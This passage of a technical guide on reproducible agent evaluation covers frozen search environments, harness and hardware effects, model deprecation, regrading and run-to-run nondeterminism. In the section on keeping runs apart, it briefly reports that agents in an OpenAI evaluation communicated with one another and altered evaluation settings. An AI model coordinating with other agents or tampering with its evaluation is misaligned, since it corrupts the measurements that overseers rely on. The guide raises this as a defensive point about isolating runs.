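4. A small language model writes a new snippet for each remaining page from the first 5,096 characters of the saved text.
5. The agent receives the results in Google's usual format, so the same search tool works in the frozen and the live environment. When the agent opens a page, it gets the saved copy.

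The new snippets matter because Google's own may describe a page as it stands today. For forecasting questions, the server also withholds any document from after the simulated present, whatever the agent requests, and each question has its own cutoff dates, according to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). Telling the agent in the prompt to ignore later pages would be a much weaker safeguard, because the agent might not obey.

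The stores of saved pages are large. In Deep Research Bench, the median claim-checking task has about 10,000 pages, and the median task that involves finding evidence on a broad subject has about 111,000. The 1,499 questions originally collected for BTF-2 have about 10,100 pages each, or 16.2 million in total. Liptay and colleagues report that a typical BTF-2 agent reads only 5 to 20 pages in full. The rest are saved because nobody knows in advance which pages an agent will open.

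One BTF-2 question asked whether Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The union had already begun a two-week warning strike, but it suspended the strike in October and signed a pay agreement with the government on 23 December. If an agent searches for the union today, Google's first results may well be about that agreement. FutureSearch saved its pages when it posed the question, so it has no copy of those reports, and RetroSearch discards them. The saved pages also cannot leak the outcome in the ways that El Lahib and colleagues describe, because nobody has updated them since.

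### Live search still sets the order

RetroSearch discards the later pages but keeps Google's present-day ranking of the rest. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) object in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that later events can push a page towards the top. In the Nigerian example, the December agreement may have drawn attention to an October article about progress in the negotiations. That article could now rank above one about the threat of a longer strike. The evidence the agent read first would then point towards the outcome, even though the agent learned nothing about December directly.

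Bosse and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but took no steps to prevent it, because they assumed the effect was minimal. They planned to study it later. Their assumption is plausible for an agent that reads well down the list of results, but less safe for one that opens only the first two or three.

Wang and colleagues also object that the same query can return different results in different runs, so the environment is not completely frozen. As new pages about a subject fill Google's first results, RetroSearch has to discard more of them, so the agent may have fewer saved pages to choose from over time.

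Both problems are worse when the runs being compared are months apart than when they are in the same week. If a team runs its old and new prompts side by side, both get nearly the same rankings, including any hints in them. If it compares a new run with a score saved in the spring, the rankings may have changed in between. This is another reason to rerun the old version, even in an environment that is supposed to be fixed.

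### Do frozen and live agents get the same results?

A frozen environment is useful only if a version that does better in it also does better on the live web. Bosse and colleagues tested this with Deep Research Bench, which then had 89 tasks of eight types. Agents had to find or derive numbers, locate datasets, trace claims to their original sources, judge whether claims were true, gather evidence, and compile lists and tables. Skilled people had worked out the answers. About 40% of the tasks came from FutureSearch's work for clients. In about a quarter of the tasks, agents had to reproduce an existing analysis with the page containing it blocked.

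The researchers put 11 models in the same kind of agent and ran each agent twice on every task in both environments. They collected all the results within two months, so that the live web would not drift far from the saved copy. Scores run from 0 to 1. These are the five models that did best on the live web:

| Model | Live web | RetroSearch |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 |
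| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Nine of the 11 models scored lower in RetroSearch, and the average fell by about 0.03. The rank correlation between the two sets of published scores is about 0.92, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the two environments rank models in broadly the same way.

This evidence is weaker for a developer choosing between two similar versions. Live scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.51, a gap wide enough that any reasonable test would separate the best of these models from the worst. Among the leaders, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking was 3 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the live web but 7 points behind it in RetroSearch, so a developer would have picked a different model in each environment. Some of that reversal may be due to chance, since there were only 89 tasks, each run twice.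 Bosse and colleagues also suggest that RetroSearch may lack pages that the live agents found, or that the web had changed since the crawl.

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) compared pastcasts made in a frozen environment with forecasts that agents made on the live web before the outcomes were known. It concluded that the two can produce comparable results. FutureSearch has since said that agents rank in a similar order in pastcasting and on live questions. That is enough for comparing versions, even if all the scores are somewhat too high or too low.

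Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinForesight*, varied how strictly they controlled the agent's search. Their benchmark covers company valuations, share returns, market reactions and financial results in China, the United States and Hong Kong. Agents forecast past events with unrestricted search, with search limited to pages whose dates or archived versions placed them before the forecast, or with that same limit plus a language model that rejected anything doubtful. The stricter controls brought scores on past events closer to scores on live ones, as would happen if leakage had affected the past scores. Because the past and live events are different questions, part of any remaining gap may come from differences in difficulty.

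All of these tests come from the people who built the environments. Based on the results, a well-controlled frozen test probably identifies large improvements correctly. An improvement of one or two points is more doubtful, because a particular model's score can differ by that much between the environments.

### Other ways to hold the web still

Other designs give up different things. Besides their criticism of RetroSearch, Wang and colleagues offer an alternative called FABENCH, which combines an archive with live pages that a model has screened. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, use the live web and filter everything the agent asks for. ForecastGym, from Tao and colleagues, replays recorded search results. The table shows how these compare with RetroSearch:

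| Environment | Can the agent write its own queries? | Does a query return the same results later? | How later information could get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetroSearch | Yes | Not always | Through the order of results |
| FABENCH, archive only | Yes | Yes | Closed off by design |
| FABENCH, with screened web | Yes | Not always | Through pages wrongly passed |
| Agentic Time Machine | Yes | Not always | Through pages wrongly passed, or the filter's knowledge of the answer |
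| ForecastGym | No | Yes, as recorded | Closed off by design |

The simplest design is a closed collection of documents with its own search program. BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for agents that answer hard research questions, uses this design. Tao and colleagues describe it as replacing live search with a curated collection so that experimenters can separate how well an agent finds documents from how well it reasons about them. Because the collection and the local search program are fixed, no outside company can change the results. However, the test leaves out the size and disorder of the real web and the search engine the agent will use in production.

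FABENCH's archive applies the same principle at a much larger scale. For its first 287 questions, all posed as of 1 July 2026, the archive holds about 20.1 million captures of news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in the last revision before that date. The search program uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words and how rare those words are. The word counts come only from documents in the archive, so nothing that happened after 1 July can affect the order of the results.

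In the full version of FABENCH, half of each results list comes from the archive and up to half from the live web. The system fetches each live page, and a language model judges whether the text was public before the cutoff. The model sees neither the question nor the answer, and it withholds a page if the timing is unclear. When agents used only the screened web, the model withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages.

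To check the reviewer, Wang and colleagues had it judge 3,087 pages again with more reasoning effort. It made the same decision on 95.7% of them. The second review flagged later information in 14 pages that had passed the first. That is 0.5% of the sample, but if the sample was typical, about 1,400 such pages passed in those runs, or more than one for every two forecasts. Most later information has no bearing on the question, so the effect on scores may be small. The check would also miss any error that the reviewer makes at both levels of effort.

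Agentic Time Machine has a more powerful filter, because the filtering model receives the question, the cutoff date and the correct answer. The model removes any search result or page that states or strongly implies the answer, or that shows a date after the cutoff. For a question about a football match between Coventry and Leicester, it removed an interview from two days after the match and a search result with the score in its title. It can catch pages that a simple date filter would pass, such as a page with an old address and a table of historical share prices that extends to the present.

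Chai and colleagues tested the filter on 61 resolved questions with five models, running each model three times. The models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 with unrestricted web access, and between 23 and 35 with the filter. The drop shows that the agents had been finding many answers online. A filter that removed too much useful evidence would also lower scores, so the drop does not show that the filtered web resembles the web before the event. Scores in the filtered environment also correlated strongly with scores on FutureX, a live leaderboard, which is better evidence of that resemblance.

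Giving the filter the answer can distort the evidence. Suppose that three of five articles published before an election correctly predict the winner, and the other two predict the loser. A filter that knows who won may mistake two of the correct predictions for leaks, leaving the agent with two articles for the loser and only one for the winner. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the filter withheld a correct forecast of award nominations published two days before the announcement. The filter also lets through pages whose dates are uncertain, and in another case an undated post with a price from a different day misled the agent. FABENCH would withhold such a page, but it would also lose some legitimate ones.

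ForecastGym recorded its search results before the outcomes were known, so it doesn't need a filter to reconstruct the past. It still hides some items, such as those showing the market's own price for the question, which an agent could copy. The agent reads the results in date order and revises its forecast each time, which lets researchers test how an agent should carry information forward. In one experiment, when Gemini 3.8 Flash started afresh each time instead of keeping notes between forecasts, its forecasts moved almost twice as much from one date to the next, and its average score over the period was slightly worse, at 0.237 against 0.228. Rereading all the earlier evidence worked about as well as keeping notes but took twice as much input.

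*FutureSim* (2026) also replays time, giving agents a chronological stream of news to search as it unfolds, and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) offers replayable environments for training forecasting agents as well as testing them. Replay suits questions about how an agent adapts to news. In ForecastGym, however, the agent can only run the queries that the makers chose when they recorded the results. A team that wants to test a new way of searching would have to start a new recording and wait for the outcomes.

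### What a closed store leaves out

Wang and colleagues' broader objection is that in any environment built from saved pages, an agent can find only what the makers chose to collect. If a revised agent looks for relevant court filings that the crawler never saved, the revision will look useless. The test therefore favours versions that search in roughly the way the crawler did. FutureSearch tried to reduce this bias by collecting pages with a fixed routine instead of an agent, but Bosse and colleagues accept that the store may still hide new approaches that a better agent would take.

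Missing pages can also make a task too easy. Bosse and colleagues point out that predicting the path to the right answer and saving the pages along it is fairly simple, but predicting all the paths to wrong answers is much harder. An agent that believes whatever it reads will do better in a store that lacks the web's misleading pages. Their store also serves only static pages, so a version that has learned to click through a website scores no higher for it.

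How much this matters depends on the subject. FABENCH allows a fairly direct test, because the same models answered the same questions with no research tools, with the archive alone, and with both the archive and the screened web. FABENCH reports rescaled Brier scores. On the original scale, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.209 without tools, 0.180 with the archive, and 0.173 with both. Across the eight models, the archive alone provided about four fifths of the improvement, and adding the web made no statistically significant difference for any single model.

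The effect of adding the web varied widely by subject. It made little difference for finance and economics, where the news covers scheduled announcements closely, but roughly doubled the improvement for technology, health and culture. Wang and colleagues suggest that the decisive evidence on these last three subjects is often on the websites of companies, regulators and trade publications, which a news archive may not contain. Those sites also tend to be updated when a product launches or a drug is approved, so undetected leakage could have contributed to the difference between subjects.

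BTF-2 provides indirect evidence about how complete RetroSearch's frozen store is. Liptay and colleagues compared agents that did their own research in the store with models that received summaries of earlier research on the live web. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 with its own research and 0.153 with the summaries, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143 and 0.141. With a more elaborate prompt, Gemini scored 0.129 with the summaries. If the store lacked a great deal of important evidence, the best score from it (0.131) would probably not be so close to the best score from the live web (0.129). This is only a rough check, because summaries leave things out and a different agent did the research behind them.

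The same researchers also ran Opus 4.6 eight times on 200 questions that had proved difficult. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers could not tell whether the store lacked the key information, the question was too hard for the agent, or something improbable had happened. A developer who treated all 89 as failures of reasoning might spend weeks rewriting a prompt when the real problem was information missing from the store.

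Missing evidence can hurt a model's forecasts. Tao and colleagues examined the cases in which their models did much worse than the prediction market, and asked a language model that knew the outcomes to attribute each case to a cause. Public information that the models never received accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as information that they misread. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies. The market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. The attribution relies on a single model's judgment in hindsight, but in the album's case a better prompt could have done little with the evidence available.

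The best environment depends on which part of the agent has changed. If a team has changed only how the agent weighs evidence, recorded search results are enough, and they remove the most noise. If the team has changed how the agent searches, it needs a large store of saved pages that the agent can query freely. The team should also confirm any gain on the live web, because the new searches may lead to pages that aren't in the store.

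Some agents cannot run in a frozen environment without modification. Bosse and colleagues could not connect commercial research products such as OpenAI's Deep Research to RetroSearch because those products come with their own search, so they tested the products on the live web, using only the 66 tasks that did not depend on blocking a page. A team whose agent uses a provider's built-in search has the same problem. The team can replace the search tool for the test, as Wang and colleagues did when they ran models in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, but it is then testing a slightly different version of the agent from the one its customers use.

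## Holding the harness, machine, model and grader constant

Even with fixed questions and stored pages, a score can change by accident. The new version may run on a machine with less memory, or in a harness whose default settings have changed since the last test. The provider may have replaced the model, or a colleague may have corrected the grader. Any of these can affect the score as much as the change the developer wants to measure.

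### The machine

A coding agent installs packages, compiles programs and runs tests, so what it can do depends on the memory and processor time it gets. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company began measuring this effect after its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

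Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. The software that runs containers needs a guaranteed allocation, which it reserves in advance, and a hard limit, at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard used a provider that let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

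Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. These are the results at three of the settings:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within chance |
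| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the limit to three times the recommendation removed almost two thirds of the errors but barely changed the score, because most of the runs that had crashed still failed once they could finish. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run saved from a crash had passed, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest must have come from agents solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had prevented.

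In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing Python's standard data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory. A generous limit lets both approaches work, so it makes the task easier for models that install the packages.

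Both versions must run on the same machine, and the developer also has to choose the right one. A new prompt that tells the agent to run a project's whole test suite after every edit, for example, might do harm on a small machine and help on a large one, even if both experiments were properly controlled. The test machine should have the same resource limits the agent will have in use.

Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit separately, far enough apart to absorb brief spikes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times each task's recommended amount meets this test, so a task with a recommended 2 GB would be guaranteed 2 GB and limited to 6 GB. Other benchmarks need their own multiple. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs each, raising memory to five times the baseline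 increased the score by only 1.54 points, probably because those tasks use less memory.

Anthropic's engineers have noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy and some runs hit their time limits. They have not measured this formally, but they suggest spreading runs over several times and days. A team comparing two versions can also alternate them so that both run under similar traffic. If the old version runs in the morning and the new one at night, the difference in traffic could favor one of them, and the team could not separate that advantage from the effect of the change.

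### The harness

FutureSearch tested a change of harness on BTF-3 by running the same models, with the same prompts and questions, in its own research harness and in the model vendors' agent SDKs, which are ready-made harnesses.

GPT-5.5's overall score was 0.009 better in its vendor's kit than in FutureSearch's own harness, at about four times the cost per forecast. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and FutureSearch had no obvious motive to exaggerate a result that counted against its own harness. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at high reasoning effort, and at maximum effort it did worse in its vendor's kit by 0.007. The maximum-effort result is weaker, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time and FutureSearch made several such comparisons.

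FutureSearch attributes the differences to turn limits, whether tools run one at a time or in parallel, and how each kit uses its reasoning budget. The effect of these settings depends on how a model works. If a harness allows ten turns, a model that requests one search per turn can make ten searches, while one that requests five per turn can make fifty. Doubling the turn limit might help the first model a great deal but only add to the cost of the second. If FutureSearch had tested the swap only on GPT-5.5 and then moved every model to its vendor's kit, it would have paid several times as much for an improvement that only one model showed.

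The vendor's kit improved GPT-5.5's score, but for the same money FutureSearch could have run its own harness about four times on each question and averaged the forecasts. On BTF-2, Liptay and colleagues averaged the forecasts of four agents, two running Claude Opus 4.6, one Gemini 3.1 Pro and one GPT-5.4. The average had a Brier score of 0.125, compared with 0.130 for Opus alone. Averaging repeated runs of a single model may help less, so a fair test would compare the vendor's kit with the average of four runs of FutureSearch's harness at equal cost.

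At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 did equally well in both harnesses on questions 30 days ahead. At 60 days, its Brier score on yes/no questions was 0.154 in the vendor's kit and about 0.145 in FutureSearch's harness. The kit did better on 51% of questions, so a developer who counted only wins would have called this a tie. The kit's average score was worse because its worst misses were larger, and large errors weigh heavily in a Brier score.

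Harness effects can be much larger in other kinds of work. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, moved seven agent benchmarks into one shared harness, keeping each benchmark's tasks and rules for success. Scores moved a long way in both directions:

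| Tasks | Model | Published score | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, databases | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| AgentBench, databases | Llama 2 70B | 13.0% | 55.5% |
| τ-bench, retail service | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench, retail service | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ²-bench, retail service | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| τ²-bench, telecoms service | GPT-4.1 mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |

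On the τ-bench retail tasks, the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo overtook GPT-4o. Judging from the run records, GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to issue short tool calls that the harness could execute directly, while GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its calls or broke the required format. On the database tasks, much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain seems to have come from replacing a text format that the original harness often failed to parse.

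These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the harness, because the scores in the third column were published by the benchmarks' makers, and the model snapshots, settings and dates may also differ. Most of the models are also old, and models without training in tool use are especially prone to formatting errors. But newer models are still sensitive to the harness. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra reversed between OpenHands and PI.

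One of the *UniACE* results shows how easily two changes can be mistaken for one. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 22.5% on a set of web-search tasks in the original harness and 59.0% in the shared one. But the shared harness also used stored pages instead of the live web. When it used the live web, the model scored 24.5%, so the new harness accounted for about 2 points of the gain and the stored pages for the other 34.5. Zhu and colleagues had built the store from the benchmark's reference sources, which would have made the answers easier to find.

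They also ran one question through both harnesses, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same search tools and live web access. The task was to name the headmistress of the school that the coach of the most successful Olympic women's football team had attended. Both runs began with the same three searches, which identified the coach. In the original harness, the agent then answered "I do not know" after three of its twenty permitted steps. In the shared harness, it went on to find the school and the headmistress.

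The original prompt told the agent to give exactly that reply if it did not know the answer. The shared harness's prompt was much longer, included a worked example of a multi-stage search, and encouraged the agent to try a different approach after an error. Any of these differences could explain the result.

A better harness can lower a score. In one safety benchmark in *UniACE*, the share of Llama 3.1 70B's interactions that the grader classed as safe fell from 31.2% to 21.0% with the shared harness. That harness seems to have executed more of the model's tool calls, including unsafe ones that formatting errors would previously have blocked.

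Much of this depends on small details of the code. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that leaves a stray comma in a tool call, where a strict parser rejects the call and a lenient one repairs it. They draw on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results with different harnesses to argue that any comparison of models should hold such details fixed.

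A team that builds on a vendor's SDK has less control over these details. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026 also affected the Claude Agent SDK, which other developers use. Anthropic had trouble reproducing one of the faults because an unrelated change to how the product displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. The team should pin the SDK version and set options such as reasoning effort explicitly, since defaults can change between releases.

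### Separating research from judgment

When one agent forecasts better than another, it may have found better evidence or made better use of similar evidence. The comparison that Liptay and colleagues made on BTF-2, between agents' own research and ready-made summaries, separates the two. These are the Brier scores for the four models they tested, which had no search tools when they worked from the summaries:

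| Model | Own research | Same summaries for all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Grok's first score covers only 1,300 of the 1,417 questions because of technical failures. Opus led by a clear margin when it did its own research but fell behind Gemini when both had the same evidence, so its lead seems to have come mainly from research. A developer using Gemini would have more to gain from improving how the agent searches than from rewriting its instructions about probability.

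The experiment does not separate the two perfectly. A model given the summaries could no longer check a doubtful claim or look up anything they omitted, and some models may depend on that more than others. Part of Opus's decline may come from losing the chance to reason in stages as it read.

A standard breakdown of the Brier score gives more detail:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − refinement

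Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened and was about 0.198 for these questions. Calibration error is large when events that an agent rates at, say, 70% happen much more or less often than that. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate the events that happened from those that did not. For GPT-5.4, the equation gives 0.198 + 0.010 − 0.057 = 0.151 with its own research and 0.198 + 0.026 − 0.068 = 0.156 with the summaries. The summaries improved refinement by 0.011 but increased calibration error by 0.016. Calibration worsened for all four models, and Liptay and colleagues do not know why.

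Individual forecasts can fail because of poor research or poor judgment. In one example, Opus had to forecast whether Brazil's lower house would approve a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025. The bill had stalled for months, but Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, and the government wanted an achievement to present. In one run, Opus made 17 searches about the bill's number and procedural status, never found the connection to the summit, and forecast 30%. In a second run, it found the connection but gave it too little weight, forecasting only 35%. The house approved the bill in October.

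Fixed summaries are also useful for comparing models. When Liptay and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro and kept the summaries and prompt the same, the score improved by 0.009 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.016). The prompt's detailed forecasting advice helped Gemini 3.1 Pro when it worked from the summaries, but Opus scored 0.131 with or without the advice when it did its own research. A prompt that works well with one model and source of evidence therefore needs testing again with another.

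### Models that change or disappear

Providers usually offer dated names alongside their aliases. A dated name such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" refers to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model. A provider can move an alias to a newer model, as OpenAI did with "chat-latest" on 7 October 2026. An experiment should therefore use a snapshot whenever the provider offers one.

However, a date in a model's name does not guarantee that the model will stay the same. In May 2025 Google released a new edition of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 05-06. Kilpatrick (2025) told developers in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the name of the previous edition, 03-25, now pointed to the new one, "so no action is required". Developers who had tested the March edition were therefore using a different model under the same name. Google had warned that preview models could change, but many developers had assumed that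 a date meant a fixed snapshot.

In a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer who had requested the March version posted an API response that listed the model version as 05-06. Anyone who had logged that field could have spotted the change immediately. Another post in the thread reported that Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, still served the March version under its original name. That claim rests on one developer's tests, but it is a good reason to record the platform as well as the model's name.

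Because of the redirection, the Aider project, which develops an open-source coding agent, could not correct a cost it had published. It had reported that running its benchmark with the March edition cost $6.32. Aider's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 benchmark cost* (2025) explains that the true cost was higher, because a software library had left the model's reasoning out of its count of tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The project had recorded the exact state of its code for every benchmark run, so it could rebuild the old software and trace the error to the library. It could not measure the correct cost, because the March edition was no longer available. Running the benchmark with the May edition cost about $37, but that edition is a different model.

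Providers also withdraw models altogether. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and the company gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and will retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026. By late January, developers will be unable to repeat METR's measurements of o3, GPT-5 or Opus 4.5 through the standard interfaces.

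Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies when it retires them. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again, but a team cannot rely on this when planning an experiment. The notice period before a shutdown is the last chance to run the old model on any new questions the team expects to use, although OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity afterward.

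Providers can also remove settings. In October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its newest interface, and recent Claude models already accepted only the default value. A team that ran its old model at temperature zero can't do the same with a new one, so comparing the new model with those old runs would change both model and temperature. It is better to rerun the old model at its default temperature while that is still possible.

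A team can keep its own copy of an open-weight model and continue using it after the developer retires it. If the team rents the model from a hosting company instead, the host becomes another source of variation. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different hosts and found that every model's score varied between hosts. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and others imposed lower length limits than they advertised. In one case, the requested level of reasoning effort never reached the model, so it performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A developer testing whether more reasoning helped would have concluded that it made no difference.

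### Graders and stored runs

Changing the grader affects every later score. Suppose the coding agent passed 60 of 100 tasks with its old prompt in March. The team then repairs some tests that had been rejecting valid solutions, and in April the agent passes 66 with a new prompt. If the team kept the code from the March runs, it can run the repaired tests on that code. If 64 of the March solutions now pass, the repaired tests account for four of the six extra passes, and the new prompt or chance accounts for the other two.

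Regrading saved runs is much cheaper than running the agent again, and it works even after the provider has retired the model. Besides the scores, the team needs to save each run's final state, such as the database for a flight-booking agent or the files for a coding agent. *UniACE* keeps each run's tool calls, final environment and logs so that researchers can later score the same runs for other qualities, such as safety.

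Forecasts are the easiest runs to regrade, because the team needs only the probability and the outcome. If FutureSearch finds that it recorded an outcome wrongly, it can correct every agent's score at once. If an agent forecast 80% on a question wrongly recorded as yes, the correction would raise its squared error from 0.04 to 0.64. About 5% of the outcomes in the original BTF-2 set may be wrong, so such corrections could matter when two agents' scores are close.

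Many tasks need a language model as the grader, for example to judge whether a written answer matches the reference. Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader model can have a sizable effect on scores. The grader can also change without notice or be retired, just like the agent's model. When it changes, the team should use the new grader to score the stored runs of both agent versions, ideally with the version labels hidden. OpenAI's evaluation service, including its graders, was due to shut down on 30 November 2026. Teams that relied on it have to move their graders elsewhere and should regrade their old runs afterwards.

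Regrading is not enough if a change affected the agent during the run. For example, τ-bench uses a second model to play the customer, and the agent's replies depend on what that customer writes. If the team replaces the customer model, it has to run both versions again. The team also has to rerun both versions if it repairs tests that the agent could see or run while working.

### Keeping runs apart

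A comparison can also be invalid because one run affects another. If two runs share a database and the first books the last seat on a flight, the second will fail even if the agent makes no mistake. Files left by the old version might help the new one. *UniACE* prevents this by giving each task its own copy of any files and databases, so the originals never change, and by starting a separate server or resetting the server to a saved state.

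Capable agents may also get around the separation. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation communicated with one another and altered evaluation settings, so a team can't assume that separate runs are independent. Dependence between runs affects the confidence intervals as well as the scores, because the usual intervals treat each run as separate evidence. If ten runs all used an answer that one of them had found, they would provide little more evidence than a single run. Agents should have no route to other runs, the grader or the evaluation's settings, and the team should check the logs for signs that they found one.

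### What to record for each run

Many of the problems in this section came to light, or could have, because someone had kept more than the score. A useful record covers the following:

| Part of the run | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Question | Its identifier, the version number of the question set, and the exact text the agent received |
| Environment | The stored copy the agent used, the simulated date, and the search service |
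| Model | The name requested, the version named in the response, the provider and platform, and the time |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature if available, and limits on length and turns, including any left at their defaults |
| Harness | The exact state of the code, the versions of all libraries and kits, the full prompt, and the tool definitions |
| Machine | The guaranteed allocation, the kill limit, the time limit, and how many runs shared the machine |
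| Result | Every message and tool call, the final answer, and the final state of the environment |
| Ending | Whether the agent finished, reached a limit, ran out of memory, or met a provider error |
| Grader | Its code or prompt, its model and version, and the score with any explanation |
| Cost | Time taken and the provider's original token counts, including reasoning |

The team should check why a run ended before discarding it and trying again. Epoch AI normally repeats runs that fail because of provider errors until none remain, which is reasonable when the fault is equally likely to affect either version. But when a container runs out of memory, the agent may have caused the crash by choosing a wasteful approach. Repeating such runs until they succeed can hide a weakness in that version. The team should set the rule for repeating runs before it sees the scores and apply it to both versions.

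## Repeated runs and question-by-question comparison

A team can hold the questions, environment, harness, machine, model and grader constant, run the same version of the agent twice, and still get different scores. The team needs to know how large this variation is before it can credit a better score to a change in the agent.

### Why identical runs differ

Most of the variation starts with the random draw that picks each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which should produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which an open-weight Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens,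 New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding when added to such a large number, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A provider's server handles many customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, and it affects the order in which the server adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one gets the higher computed probability.

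Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown, about 34% on average. A team that hosts its own open-weight model can therefore get repeatable output if it accepts slower inference, but a customer of a hosted model usually can't. The hardware also has to stay the same. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), output at temperature zero changed with the type and number of GPUs.

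An agent magnifies small differences between runs because it reads its own earlier output at every later step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. Qwen3-32B tried twice, at temperature zero, to add a method to a Django class. Its reasoning was the same for the first 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The former looked in a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program, while the latter searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

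Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding, the median point of divergence was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero, so lowering the temperature to zero only delayed divergence. Tools also add variation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a fixed random seed cannot keep a web page unchanged or prevent a request from timing out.

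### How much scores move between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each pairing at the model's recommended temperature and at zero, ten times each, which made 60,000 runs. These are five of the twelve configurations:

| Model and harness | Temperature | Mean pass rate | Lowest and highest | Standard deviation |
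|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 31.6% to 37.0% | 1.5 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% to 32.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% to 21.4% | 1.0 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% to 65.0% | 1.1 |
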